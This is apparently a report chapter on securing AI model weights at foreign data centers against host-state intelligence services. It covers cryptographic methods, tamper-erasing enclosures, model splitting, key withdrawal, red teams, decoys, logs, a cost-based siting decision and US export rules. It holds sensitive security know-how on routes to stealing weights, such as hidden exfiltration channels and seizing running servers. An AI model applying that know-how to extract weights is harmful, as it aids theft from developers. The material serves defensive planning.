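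*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of hosted models and concludes that cryptographic methods give the strongest guarantees, but that most tests stop at models the size of BERT. If these methods ever became fast enough, they would protect the weights even from a host that took every server. The host would still have the encrypted copy, though, and could read it if someone later broke the underlying mathematics. These methods rely on the same family of mathematical problems as the post-quantum standard ML-KEM, whose long-run security Anthropic now trusts somewhat less.

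Jayashankar and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption also doesn't guarantee that the server computed the right thing, so a host service could still corrupt the answers.

### Splitting secrets between two servers

Secure multi-party computation splits every secret number between computers that different people control. Suppose two servers keep only the last two digits of every result. The operator splits a weight of 7 into random shares of 52 and 55, which add up to 107, or 7. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. To multiply the weight by a known input of 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3, which gives 56 and 65. These add up to 121, or 21, which is 7 × 3.

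If the input is secret too, the usual method, which *CryptPEFT* (2025) describes, gives the servers shares of two random numbers and of their product in advance, for example 4, 6 and 24. Together the servers reveal the weight minus 4, which is 3, and the input minus 6, which is −3. This doesn't expose the weight or the input, because nobody knows the random numbers and the servers use them only once. The servers can then work out shares of 24 + (3 × 6) + (−3 × 4) + (3 × −3), which is 21, the weight times the input.

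Splitting the computation between two servers is much faster than homomorphic encryption when the servers are close together. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports running Llama-3.1-8B on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds. Each run used up 160 gigabytes of prepared random material, which would take more than 20 minutes to deliver over a 1-gigabit-per-second line.

Distance is a bigger problem, because the servers have to keep exchanging messages. Ma and colleagues project that one run of BERT-Base would take 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower link with a 4-millisecond round trip. Their figures imply about 1,100 exchanges per run. Between Abu Dhabi and Frankfurt, where a round trip takes about 100 milliseconds, the servers would spend nearly two minutes of each run waiting for messages, and the example site's model is thousands of times larger than BERT-Base.

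The method protects the weights only if no one controls both servers. If both are in the same hall, the host gets both shares, and the same might happen if they are in two countries that exchange intelligence. Ma and colleagues also assume that both servers follow the protocol, which a captured server may not do. The method is therefore unsuitable for running a frontier model abroad, but it works well for small secrets such as encryption keys.

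### Enclosures that erase their keys

Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, small computers in sealed cases. A typical high-end module has a film of very fine conductive tracks wrapped around its circuit board, with resin on top. A battery-powered circuit constantly measures the tracks. If someone drills or cuts through them, their resistance changes and the circuit erases a small memory that holds the master key. The module's other secrets are encrypted with that key, so erasing a few bytes makes them all unreadable. Because very cold memory chips keep their contents for a while after losing power, the module also erases the key when the temperature drops too far.

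FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, and Level 3 requires the module to erase its keys when someone opens a cover or door. At Level 4, the highest, the module must detect penetration from any direction and erase its keys at once. Testers also push the temperature and voltage outside the normal range to check that the module shuts down or erases its keys, and the module must resist deliberately induced faults. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues specifies at least Level 3 for network encryptors.

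A certificate does not show that a module would survive years of work in a state laboratory. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard's designers did not have such attackers in mind. An intruder may not even need to open the case. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 by exploiting a flaw in the commands its software accepted, although its hardware had the highest certification of its time.

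Nobody sells an enclosure of this kind for AI servers. Gekker and colleagues consulted leaders in industry, government and research, who ranked a tamper-proof "secure weight module" as the eighth most important priority in AI security. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developing one would take between 18 months and four years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by states as an open research problem.

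Making the enclosure as large as a rack causes several difficulties:

- **Heat.** A cryptographic card gives off perhaps 25 watts, which can escape through resin and metal. A rack of four AI servers gives off more than 40 kilowatts, so coolant pipes have to pass through the protective layer, and each opening needs its own sensors.
- **False alarms.** A module measuring 15 by 10 by 2 centimeters has a surface of 400 square centimeters, and a rack has more than 200 times as much. Suppose the module gives one false alarm in 100 years and alarms rise in proportion to the surface. The example site's 250 weight racks would then have more than one false alarm a day between them.
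- **Repairs.** If 3 percent of the chips fail each year, staff would have to open a rack about 240 times a year. Each repair gives someone a chance to add a device, and the enclosure cannot tell whether a technician is honest.
- **Readable weights.** Erasing a key does nothing to weights already in a chip's memory. An H100 can overwrite its 80 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds at full speed, but only if it still has power and its software still obeys the alarm.

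A smaller enclosure avoids most of this. Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper protection around the chip's computing cores and memory, where the data is readable, and encryption of all data that leaves them. Repair crews could then still work on the rest of the rack. The operator could leave failed chips in place until it replaces the whole server, so nobody needs to open a sealed module.

Such a module would make theft much harder for an officer who has ten minutes with a server. Its protection would be less certain in a laboratory, because the service could buy identical modules and practice on them before attacking the captured one. Waiting for the battery to run out would not help, because a well-designed module erases its key before that happens.

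### Keeping part of the model elsewhere

A language model is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them in order. An operator could run the first half of the layers abroad and the second half at home, so that the host state never has a complete copy. Each token would then require a round trip across the border. If that took a tenth of a second, a 500-token answer would take 50 seconds longer. The servers could work on other requests in the meantime, so the delay would mostly affect users rather than server capacity.

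The link between the two halves would have to carry far more data than one that carries only text. Between layers, each token is a list of thousands of numbers. A list of 10,000 numbers at 2 bytes each takes up 20 kilobytes, compared with about 4 bytes for the token as text. If the example site's 1,000 weight servers each handled 10,000 tokens a second, they would send 1.6 terabits per second across the border. A link that fast could carry out a terabyte in 5 seconds, so it would rule out a strict bandwidth cap. The operator would also have to build half of its computing capacity at home, which removes much of the reason to build abroad.

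Half a model cannot answer questions on its own, but it can save a thief a great deal of training. A host service that controls the foreign half also sees what goes to the missing layers and can often infer what comes back, so it can train replacements to imitate them. Holding back only a few of the deeper layers might hinder the thief very little. Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that some open models lost little on question-answering tests after the team removed up to half of their layers, mostly the deeper ones, and slightly retrained what was left.

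Splitting works better for a private model built on a public one. In *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025), the private layers stay on the owner's server and the public ones run elsewhere. Each use of a private layer requires two messages, and communication takes up most of the running time. Some designs in the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) divide the model before training, so that private data shapes only the protected part. A developer whose whole model is secret has no public part to run abroad.

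An operator could also keep all the learned weights at home. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a system in which the weights stay with the provider, and a protected machine on the customer's side does only the operations that need no weights. Used at a foreign site, this design would keep the weights out of the host's reach, but the site would do little of the computation, because most of it is multiplying by the weights.

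Another approach keeps a small protected area on the same server and gives the fast chip only disguised weights. The protected area must undo the disguise with much less work than the chip's multiplication takes, so the disguise has to be fairly simple. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke one such scheme, ArrowCloak, by exploiting a mathematical regularity in the disguised weights. An operator should not rely on a new scheme of this kind until other researchers have spent several years trying to break it.

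Splitting the model inside the building is probably the most practical version. If the operator spreads each copy over eight servers in eight locked rooms, a thief who carries out one server gets an eighth of the weights. The connections between rooms need to be fast and encrypted, but the delay is only a few microseconds. This does little against an intruder who controls the software on all eight servers, but it reduces what a fire crew in one room could expose.

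### Withdrawing keys from abroad

Some suppliers already offer to run secret models on machines they don't own. In NVIDIA's reference design, the model provider delivers the weights fully encrypted and keeps control of them, while the customer runs the hardware. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) distinguishes this kind of control over keys and access rules from execution confidentiality, which prevents the people running the machines from reading the data during the computation. An operator that holds the keys abroad has control, but the people running the machines may still be able to read the data.

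The operator withdraws a key by telling its key service to stop sending it. The effect depends on what the servers are doing at the time.

| State of the weights | What the host can get | What withdrawing the key achieves |
|---|---|---|
| On a server that is switched off | Encrypted files | Keeps the weights secret for as long as the encryption holds |
| In the memory of a running server | Readable weights, if it can extract them | Nothing until the server restarts or erases its memory |
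| Already copied elsewhere | A working model | Denies the host only later models, if they use new keys |

An intelligence service that wants the weights will therefore keep the power on and cut the connection to block any order to erase the memory. A timer that erases the keys when renewals stop arriving would still work, unless the service controls the software that reads the clock.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss moving this control into the chip, which would run only with a valid license. Governments might use such chips to enforce AI rules, and an operator could issue short-lived licenses from abroad so that the chips would soon stop working if the host seized the site. The host could still run stolen weights on other chips, though, and a stopped chip may keep the weights in its memory unless its designers also make it erase them.

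Withdrawing keys protects a site much better against open force than against covert access, because the operator has to know that something is wrong before it can respond. It will know about a seizure or a diplomatic break, but if a technician quietly copies the weights, the operator has no reason to act, and the key service keeps supplying the servers with keys.

A thief or a government order could reach the key service at headquarters, so the operator can split the key into shares, as in multi-party computation, and keep them in two countries. Adding two 32-byte shares takes almost no time, so this adds far less overhead than splitting the weights. If each service sends its share separately to a server that has passed its checks, and neither service ever assembles the key, nobody can obtain the whole key from one office. A server can't restart unless it can reach both services, so each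 country should keep a spare copy of its own share.

### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's August 2026 design starts with the building and its circuits instead of adding safeguards to commercial servers. It covers only inference, not training, and aims for Security Level 5.

Partitions divide the system so that the user-facing parts do not hold the weights. Data diodes let data pass between the parts in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of a fiber and only a sensor at the other, so no signal can travel back, whatever software an intruder installs. A service that answers questions needs one path in and another out. Weights could leave along the outward path, so something on that path has to check the format and amount of the data.

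Formal verification provides evidence that the critical parts do what they should. Engineers write down exactly how a component must behave, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that it does so in every case, whereas ordinary testing covers only some cases. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Proofs are much harder for large programs, which is one reason to follow RAND's advice to build small components with as few features as possible.

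RAND claims that proven technology is enough to build such sites today. That is plausible for the separate parts, since diodes and verified software already exist, but less certain for the whole, because RAND also recommends that developers begin detailed design and prototyping. The design also has stated limits. Limited connectivity would stop a chatbot from freely searching the web or using outside tools. Fixed software would be awkward for a company that changes its models and serving code every few weeks. Restricted physical access makes repairs slower.

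The diodes work the same way in every country, but some of these limits become advantages on a host state's land. A site with few connections gives the host's carriers little to attack, and software that rarely changes requires fewer deliveries and visitors.

The physical assumptions are less reliable. A proof applies to the component as designed, but the host's customs officers may have altered the one that arrived. Such proofs also do not normally cover a chip's radio emissions or what a probe could read from a circuit board. Restricting physical access depends on guards and police, whom the host state licenses or employs.

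A building like this would make remote theft by the host very difficult and brief visits much less useful. It would not protect the weights if the host kept a running server for weeks, unless the chips were inside modules that erase the weights, which nobody makes yet. A government that needs such a site for national security or emergency response, the main uses RAND recommends, can usually build it on its own territory.

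## Testing the site and deciding what to run there

Before the site opens, nobody knows how well its safeguards work, because no intruder has tried to get past them. The operator has to test them before an intruder does, and then decide which models they protect well enough to keep there.

### Red teams with physical access

A red team attacks a site the way a real adversary would and reports what worked. At a site abroad, the team should start with what the host state's intelligence service already has, such as the floor plans from the planning office, the guards' shift list and the key from the fire service's lockbox. The testers should come from outside the company and from a third country, and the staff on duty should not know when the test will happen.

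Getting through the gate is probably the less useful part of the test, since fire crews and inspectors will get in anyway. The operator learns more by letting the team spend ten minutes alone with a rack and hide a harmless device, then having the site's staff carry out their normal inspection without knowing whether the team left anything.

The testers can also alter a few servers at the integrator's plant before shipment, so the operator can measure how often its inspectors recognize an implant. That rate determines how many servers they need to check after customs. Small trials measure it imprecisely. If inspectors find 18 of 20 planted devices, their measured success rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 72 percent. The measured rate also applies only to the kinds of device the testers thought of.

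Some routes are hard to rehearse. The testers cannot break into a customs warehouse, and posing as police is a crime in most countries. Even authorized testers can be arrested. In September 2019 two employees of the security firm Coalfire entered an Iowa courthouse at night under a contract with the state's court administration. The county sheriff, who had not agreed to the test, arrested them, and prosecutors took more than four months to drop the charges.

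A letter from a foreign company would carry less weight with the police than that contract did. The operator could warn the police beforehand, but then the host would learn when the test will happen and what the company worries about. It is probably better to brief a local lawyer, give the testers a letter of authorization, and keep their report abroad, because it lists ways into the site.

### Surprise teardowns

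Inspecting a sample of each shipment will miss anything added to a server later. The operator should therefore keep taking servers apart to inspect them after the site opens, choosing which ones with random numbers generated abroad.

Suppose one of the example site's 1,000 weight servers contains an implant, and staff take apart 20 randomly chosen servers each week. They would have about a 65 percent chance of finding it within a year, or 41 percent if they recognize only half the implants they see. This would require four technicians if each server takes a working day. Servers already inspected should stay in the draw, because otherwise an intruder would know which machines are safe to alter.

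The servers cost about $300,000 each, so they have to go back into use after a teardown. A technician could therefore add a device during any teardown, so two people should do the work on camera.

Keeping an inspection secret from the host is harder than staffing it. If specialists fly in, the host can tell from their visa applications roughly when they will arrive. In Moscow, the operators of the typewriter implants switched them off when American inspectors visited. Resident staff can do routine teardowns without giving the host notice. When specialists are necessary, the data center's operator can select the servers for inspection before applying for visas and lock them up under guard, so that nobody can remove an implant while the applications are processed.

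### Decoys

A decoy is something no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so almost any use of it is a sign of an intruder. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who looked after computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, noticed a hacker in the laboratory's system. He later invented a missile-defense project and filled its directory with fake files. The hacker stayed connected long enough for the phone companies to trace him to Hanover, West Germany. Months later, a man in Pittsburgh wrote to the fictitious project asking for documents that only a reader of the fake files could have known of. In 1990 a German court convicted the hacker and two accomplices of spying for the KGB.

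An AI operator can plant several kinds of decoy:

- **Login keys.** A fake key sits among the real ones, and the key service abroad raises an alarm if anyone presents it. With 10 decoys among 60 keys, an intruder who tries five at random has about a 61 percent chance of using at least one.
- **Documents.** A fake memo names a web address or phone number that appears nowhere else.
- **Weights.** A terabyte file has the name of the newest model and contains a useless one. A thief with only a slow hidden channel would waste months sending it out.
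- **Marked copies.** The operator changes the last digits of a few chosen weights differently at each site. A leaked copy then shows which site it came from, unless the thief has rounded or retrained it.

Stoll's decoy worked because somebody acted on it where he could see. If a careful service reads stolen files on a disconnected computer and runs a stolen model only for its own analysts, neither the memo nor the marked copy of the model produces any signal. Decoy login keys are the best of the four, because a thief has to contact the operator's systems to use one. But a service that copies only the key a server is using at that moment will never take a decoy. Local staff should not know which items are fake.

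### Logs in two countries

An intruder who controls a site's computers can delete the record of the intrusion. If the operator sends a copy of every log entry, as it is written, to a computer in another country that nobody at the site can change, a deleted entry shows up as a difference between the two copies.

The comparison finds more if the two countries record different things. The key service at headquarters logs each release of a key, and the site logs each restart and each repair order. Every release should match a restart, and every restart should have a reason. On the operator's own links, the encryptors can number their packets so that both ends agree on what was sent. That would expose a hidden channel of 1 megabit per second. Such a channel carries about 11 gigabytes a day, or 0.3 percent of the 3.5 terabytes of text that the example site's weight servers could produce. The same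 channel could go unnoticed in public traffic, which has no trusted machine at the other end to count it.

Two logs can match and both be wrong if the same sensor feeds both of them false data, as with a camera that replays an old recording. An operator should therefore compare sources that different people maintain, such as badge readers that a local firm services and rack sensors that the operator's own staff installed.

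### What a clean result proves

An operator learns a great deal from a test that finds something, but a clean result is harder to interpret because a state service chooses its methods with such tests in mind.

In the earlier example of searching a building, a clean result lowered the estimated chance of a hidden device from 20 percent to 9 percent. If the service has prepared for the tests, they might have only a 20 percent chance of finding a device, and a clean result would then lower the estimate only to 17 percent. If half of the possible devices are undetectable by any of the tests, even a hundred clean rounds would leave an 11 percent chance that one is present.

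A clean result also shows only that testers found nothing at the time. The altered device the NSA placed in Syria made no contact for months. A service may likewise leave an implant idle while the site runs a model the service does not want, then activate the implant when a better model arrives. Two years without a detected compromise on an older model is therefore weak evidence that the newest one would be safe there, although a company under pressure to use its expensive servers may be tempted to treat that record as proof.

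Tests that find nothing show that staff follow procedures when they don't expect a check, and that a less careful intruder would probably have been caught. They also force an intelligence service that is already inside to work slowly and avoid anything the operator measures. But they cannot show that a site is safe for assets whose loss the operator could not accept.

### Which work belongs at the site

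In its August 2026 paper, Brookings framed the policy question as which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. Its framework for answering is due over the following nine months, so an operator deciding now has to build its own. The two figures that matter most are how much the operator loses if someone copies the model and how long the secret stays valuable.

| Workload | What a thief gains from a copy | Time until the secret ages |
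|---|---|---|
| Public models | Nothing that is not already available | None, since the weights are public |
| The operator's older models | A working model that rivals have roughly matched | Months |
| Customer inference on a frontier model | The operator's best product, without its restrictions | One to two years |
| Training | Every saved version of the model, plus the code and methods | One to two years for the weights; for methods, until rivals discover them |
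| Unreleased research models | A model nobody can buy yet, and advance knowledge of the developer's plans | Until a year or two after release |

Weights lose value because they become cheaper to match. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as it did from 2012 to 2023, a model that cost $1 billion to train costs about $125 million to match two years later.

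User data can stay sensitive for decades, whichever model handled it, so a site that runs only public models may still hold data that stays sensitive longer than a frontier laboratory's secrets. The site also has to protect its models from tampering, since an intelligence service could change a public model's answers as easily as a secret one's.

Training is the hardest workload to protect abroad, and it has the least reason to be there because it does not have to be near customers. A large run spreads sensitive data across most of the site, so the operator can no longer keep the weights on 1,000 randomly chosen servers, and a single altered server anywhere may give access to them. Brookings puts inference for research in the same sensitive group as training. An operator that sorts jobs only into "training" and "inference" would miss this, because an unreleased model answering its developers'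 questions looks technically just like a chatbot.

### A decision for the example site

Suppose the operator has taken all the safeguards described so far and must now choose a model for the 1,000 weight servers. The candidates are its strongest model, at 1 terabyte, and a 100-gigabyte model that is about as good as last year's best.

| Route | Weights | User data |
|---|---|---|
| Devices hidden in the building | Narrowed | Narrowed |
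| Radio emissions, from outside tested shielding | Closed | Closed |
| Implants added at customs | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Taps on the host's cables | Narrowed | Content narrowed; who connects and when stays open |
| False certificates and rerouted connections | Closed, if staff never administer servers through the public address | Narrowed |
| Maintenance crews and guards | Narrowed | Narrowed |
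| Fire crews and police, with a full inspection afterwards | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Hacked administrator account | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| A running server in the service's hands for hours or days | Open | Narrowed, if the site deletes each conversation |

The rating depends on the last row. In an emergency, officials can lawfully keep the operator's staff out, cut the building's network connection and leave the power on. Specialists could then work on a server whose chips hold readable weights. The operator would know about the emergency but might never learn whether anyone had copied the model. A timer that wipes the memory would shorten the time available, but the service would control the machine it runs on. More guards, seals or encryption would not change the rating, because these protect the server before this point.

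The risks from the narrowed routes also add up. If each of the seven narrowed or open routes to the weights carried a 1 percent risk of theft a year, the combined risk would be nearly 7 percent a year. But the operator can keep spending money to lower the risk on the narrowed routes.

Since the operator cannot close the open route, it has to consider what a theft would cost. Suppose theft of the strongest model would cost it $10 billion and theft of the smaller one $1 billion, and the strongest would earn $300 million a year more at this site. Running the strongest model there pays only if the annual chance of theft is below about 3.3 percent. The threshold is lower if the operator can serve customers who need the strongest model from its home country. If doing so kept $200 million of the extra earnings, the chance of theft would have to be below about 1.1 percent. Nobody can estimate the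 true chance well enough to know whether it is below these thresholds.

The host is also easier to deter from stealing the smaller model. If the host would lose $3 billion by being caught and the smaller model's weights are worth $100 million to it, a chance of exposure of about 3 percent is enough to deter theft. For weights worth $1 billion, the chance would have to be about 33 percent.

The smaller model is easier to steal, which is its one disadvantage. With bandwidth capped at 1 megabit per second, a thief could send it out in 9 days instead of 93, which leaves the operator less time to notice. A single AI chip can also hold all of it.

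Based on these numbers, the operator should run the smaller model at the site, serve the strongest model from its home country, and keep training and unreleased models off the site entirely. It should reconsider if sealed chip modules that erase their weights come onto the market. A friendlier government would not be reason enough, since the open route would still be available and the next government might be less friendly.

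### What the United States has required

Export licenses let Washington impose conditions on data centers abroad. Their main purpose has been to keep American chips and computing power away from China, and most of the conditions reflect that.

The conditions on the November 2025 chip approvals for G42 and Humain are the closest thing to security terms for Gulf sites. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was to monitor compliance. Only parts of the terms are public. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* reports that the Saudi talks covered where the chips would be stored, who would have access to them and what network they would join, and that the United States barred Chinese equipment from the data centers.

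For the UAE, a newer rule took effect on July 10, 2026, four days before its publication in the government's official journal. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that the change is narrower than a general opening. These buyers can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
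- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies by then or BIS renews their approval
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Everyone else still needs a license, including UAE state-owned companies. The rule makes it easier for the eight American companies to import some security equipment, such as thermal cameras, but it sets no standards for guarding the buildings, cables or weights.

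One provision may even help a host service. An operator has to assume that any laboratory attacking its chips has practiced on identical ones, and Emirati government agencies can now buy those chips without Washington's approval. Restrictions on military and other sensitive uses still apply, but a purchase for an ordinary government cloud would not look suspicious.

Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment. The law firm King & Spalding listed it in the restricted groups at the time of the January 2025 AI rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule in force since November 19 restores license requirements for those groups. Unless Saudi Arabia's classification has changed, Humain's chips still need licenses, and BIS can still attach security conditions to those licenses.

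The November rule also restricts data centers anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or fewer than 100 of the example site's servers. Data centers already above it have 90 days to obtain a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires them to check who owns their customers. This would make it harder for a Chinese company to become a large tenant at a shared site, but it would not stop a front company from renting a single rack to be near someone else's servers.

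The same rule formally repealed most of the January 2025 AI rule, which the government had never enforced. The repeal removed the export-control category for model weights, so that category no longer restricts a company from storing a secret model in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

An older program comes closer to covering the host state's routes. Since October 2024, BIS has been able to approve individual data center operators in advance as "validated end users". Under its guidelines, which CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still listed in August 2026, operators are expected to have established physical, cyber and personnel security standards and no ties to certain foreign military bodies. An operator should check whether the November repeal changed them. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) adds that the host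 country has to give the US government assurances about the technology. Those assurances can help against smuggling, which the host can police, but they offer little protection against the host's own intelligence service, because it works for the government that gives them.

These conditions relate to several host-state routes, mainly staff, tenants and access to the building. None of the published conditions deals with customs inspections, carriers or fire crews. An operator that meets every US requirement would still have to deal with nearly everything in the worked example's table on its own.

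### The debate over siting abroad

Those who want frontier weights kept at home argue that by hosting them abroad, the United States gives up control it cannot easily recover. Brookings warns that host states could gain leverage over American technology and use it in a diplomatic dispute, because moving a data center is expensive. Critics in Just Security also question the commercial case. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. They calculate that a site in the UAE would probably earn less than one at home if the war adds a six-month delay, 10 percent to construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July.

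The case for keeping work at home is strongest for training and research. It is weaker for customer inference, because a company short of power at home may have to serve fewer people if it doesn't run inference abroad. Several American states are considering moratoriums on new data centers.

Others hold that security standards matter more than location. The validated end user program rests on this idea, since it approves operators for their practices as well as their location. The argument is strong against remote hackers, who can attack a badly run site in Virginia as easily as one in Riyadh. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, who has an obvious interest in the matter, went further and said that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security, as Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

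The disagreement is about whether any standard can work without the host's cooperation. Most existing standards assume that police and customs officers are honest. RAND's design for a secure inference site tries to rely on them less. So does *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), which proposes a site with fixed software, no networking and very few people present. If developers can build such sites and add chips that erase their weights, location will matter much less. Until then, a standard can narrow the host's routes but will leave open the one that decided the example.

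A third group sees overseas sites as a source of influence. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, places the Gulf sales within a policy of "Compute Diplomacy". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the July rule by citing the UAE's military partnership, its commitment to preventing the diversion of technology, and a promise to match Gulf projects with investment in American data centers. This group argues that if American companies stay away, Gulf governments will buy Chinese systems and Washington will have no say.

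A critique in Just Security responds that the influence may run the other way. It finds no new Emirati security commitments in the July rule and expects the rule to increase the UAE's weight in American AI policy. But it mentions a reported promise that G42, the builder of the Abu Dhabi campus, will become mostly American-owned, which would give Washington more oversight. Even then, the Emirati state would still control the carriers, customs and the police.

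Gaining influence in the Gulf may not require keeping frontier weights there. A year-old model is still useful to customers in the region, and most recent Gulf deals apply existing technology, such as industrial AI for Saudi Aramco and the banking tools G42 is building with Santander. An American company could offer such services without risking its strongest model. But Gulf governments may not be satisfied, since they originally wanted chips powerful enough to train their own frontier models.

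Most of this debate is written from a US perspective, so much of it has different implications for a European or Asian company. Keeping weights at home would also mean keeping them out of the United States, a host state with most of the world's largest AI sites and some of the most capable intelligence services.
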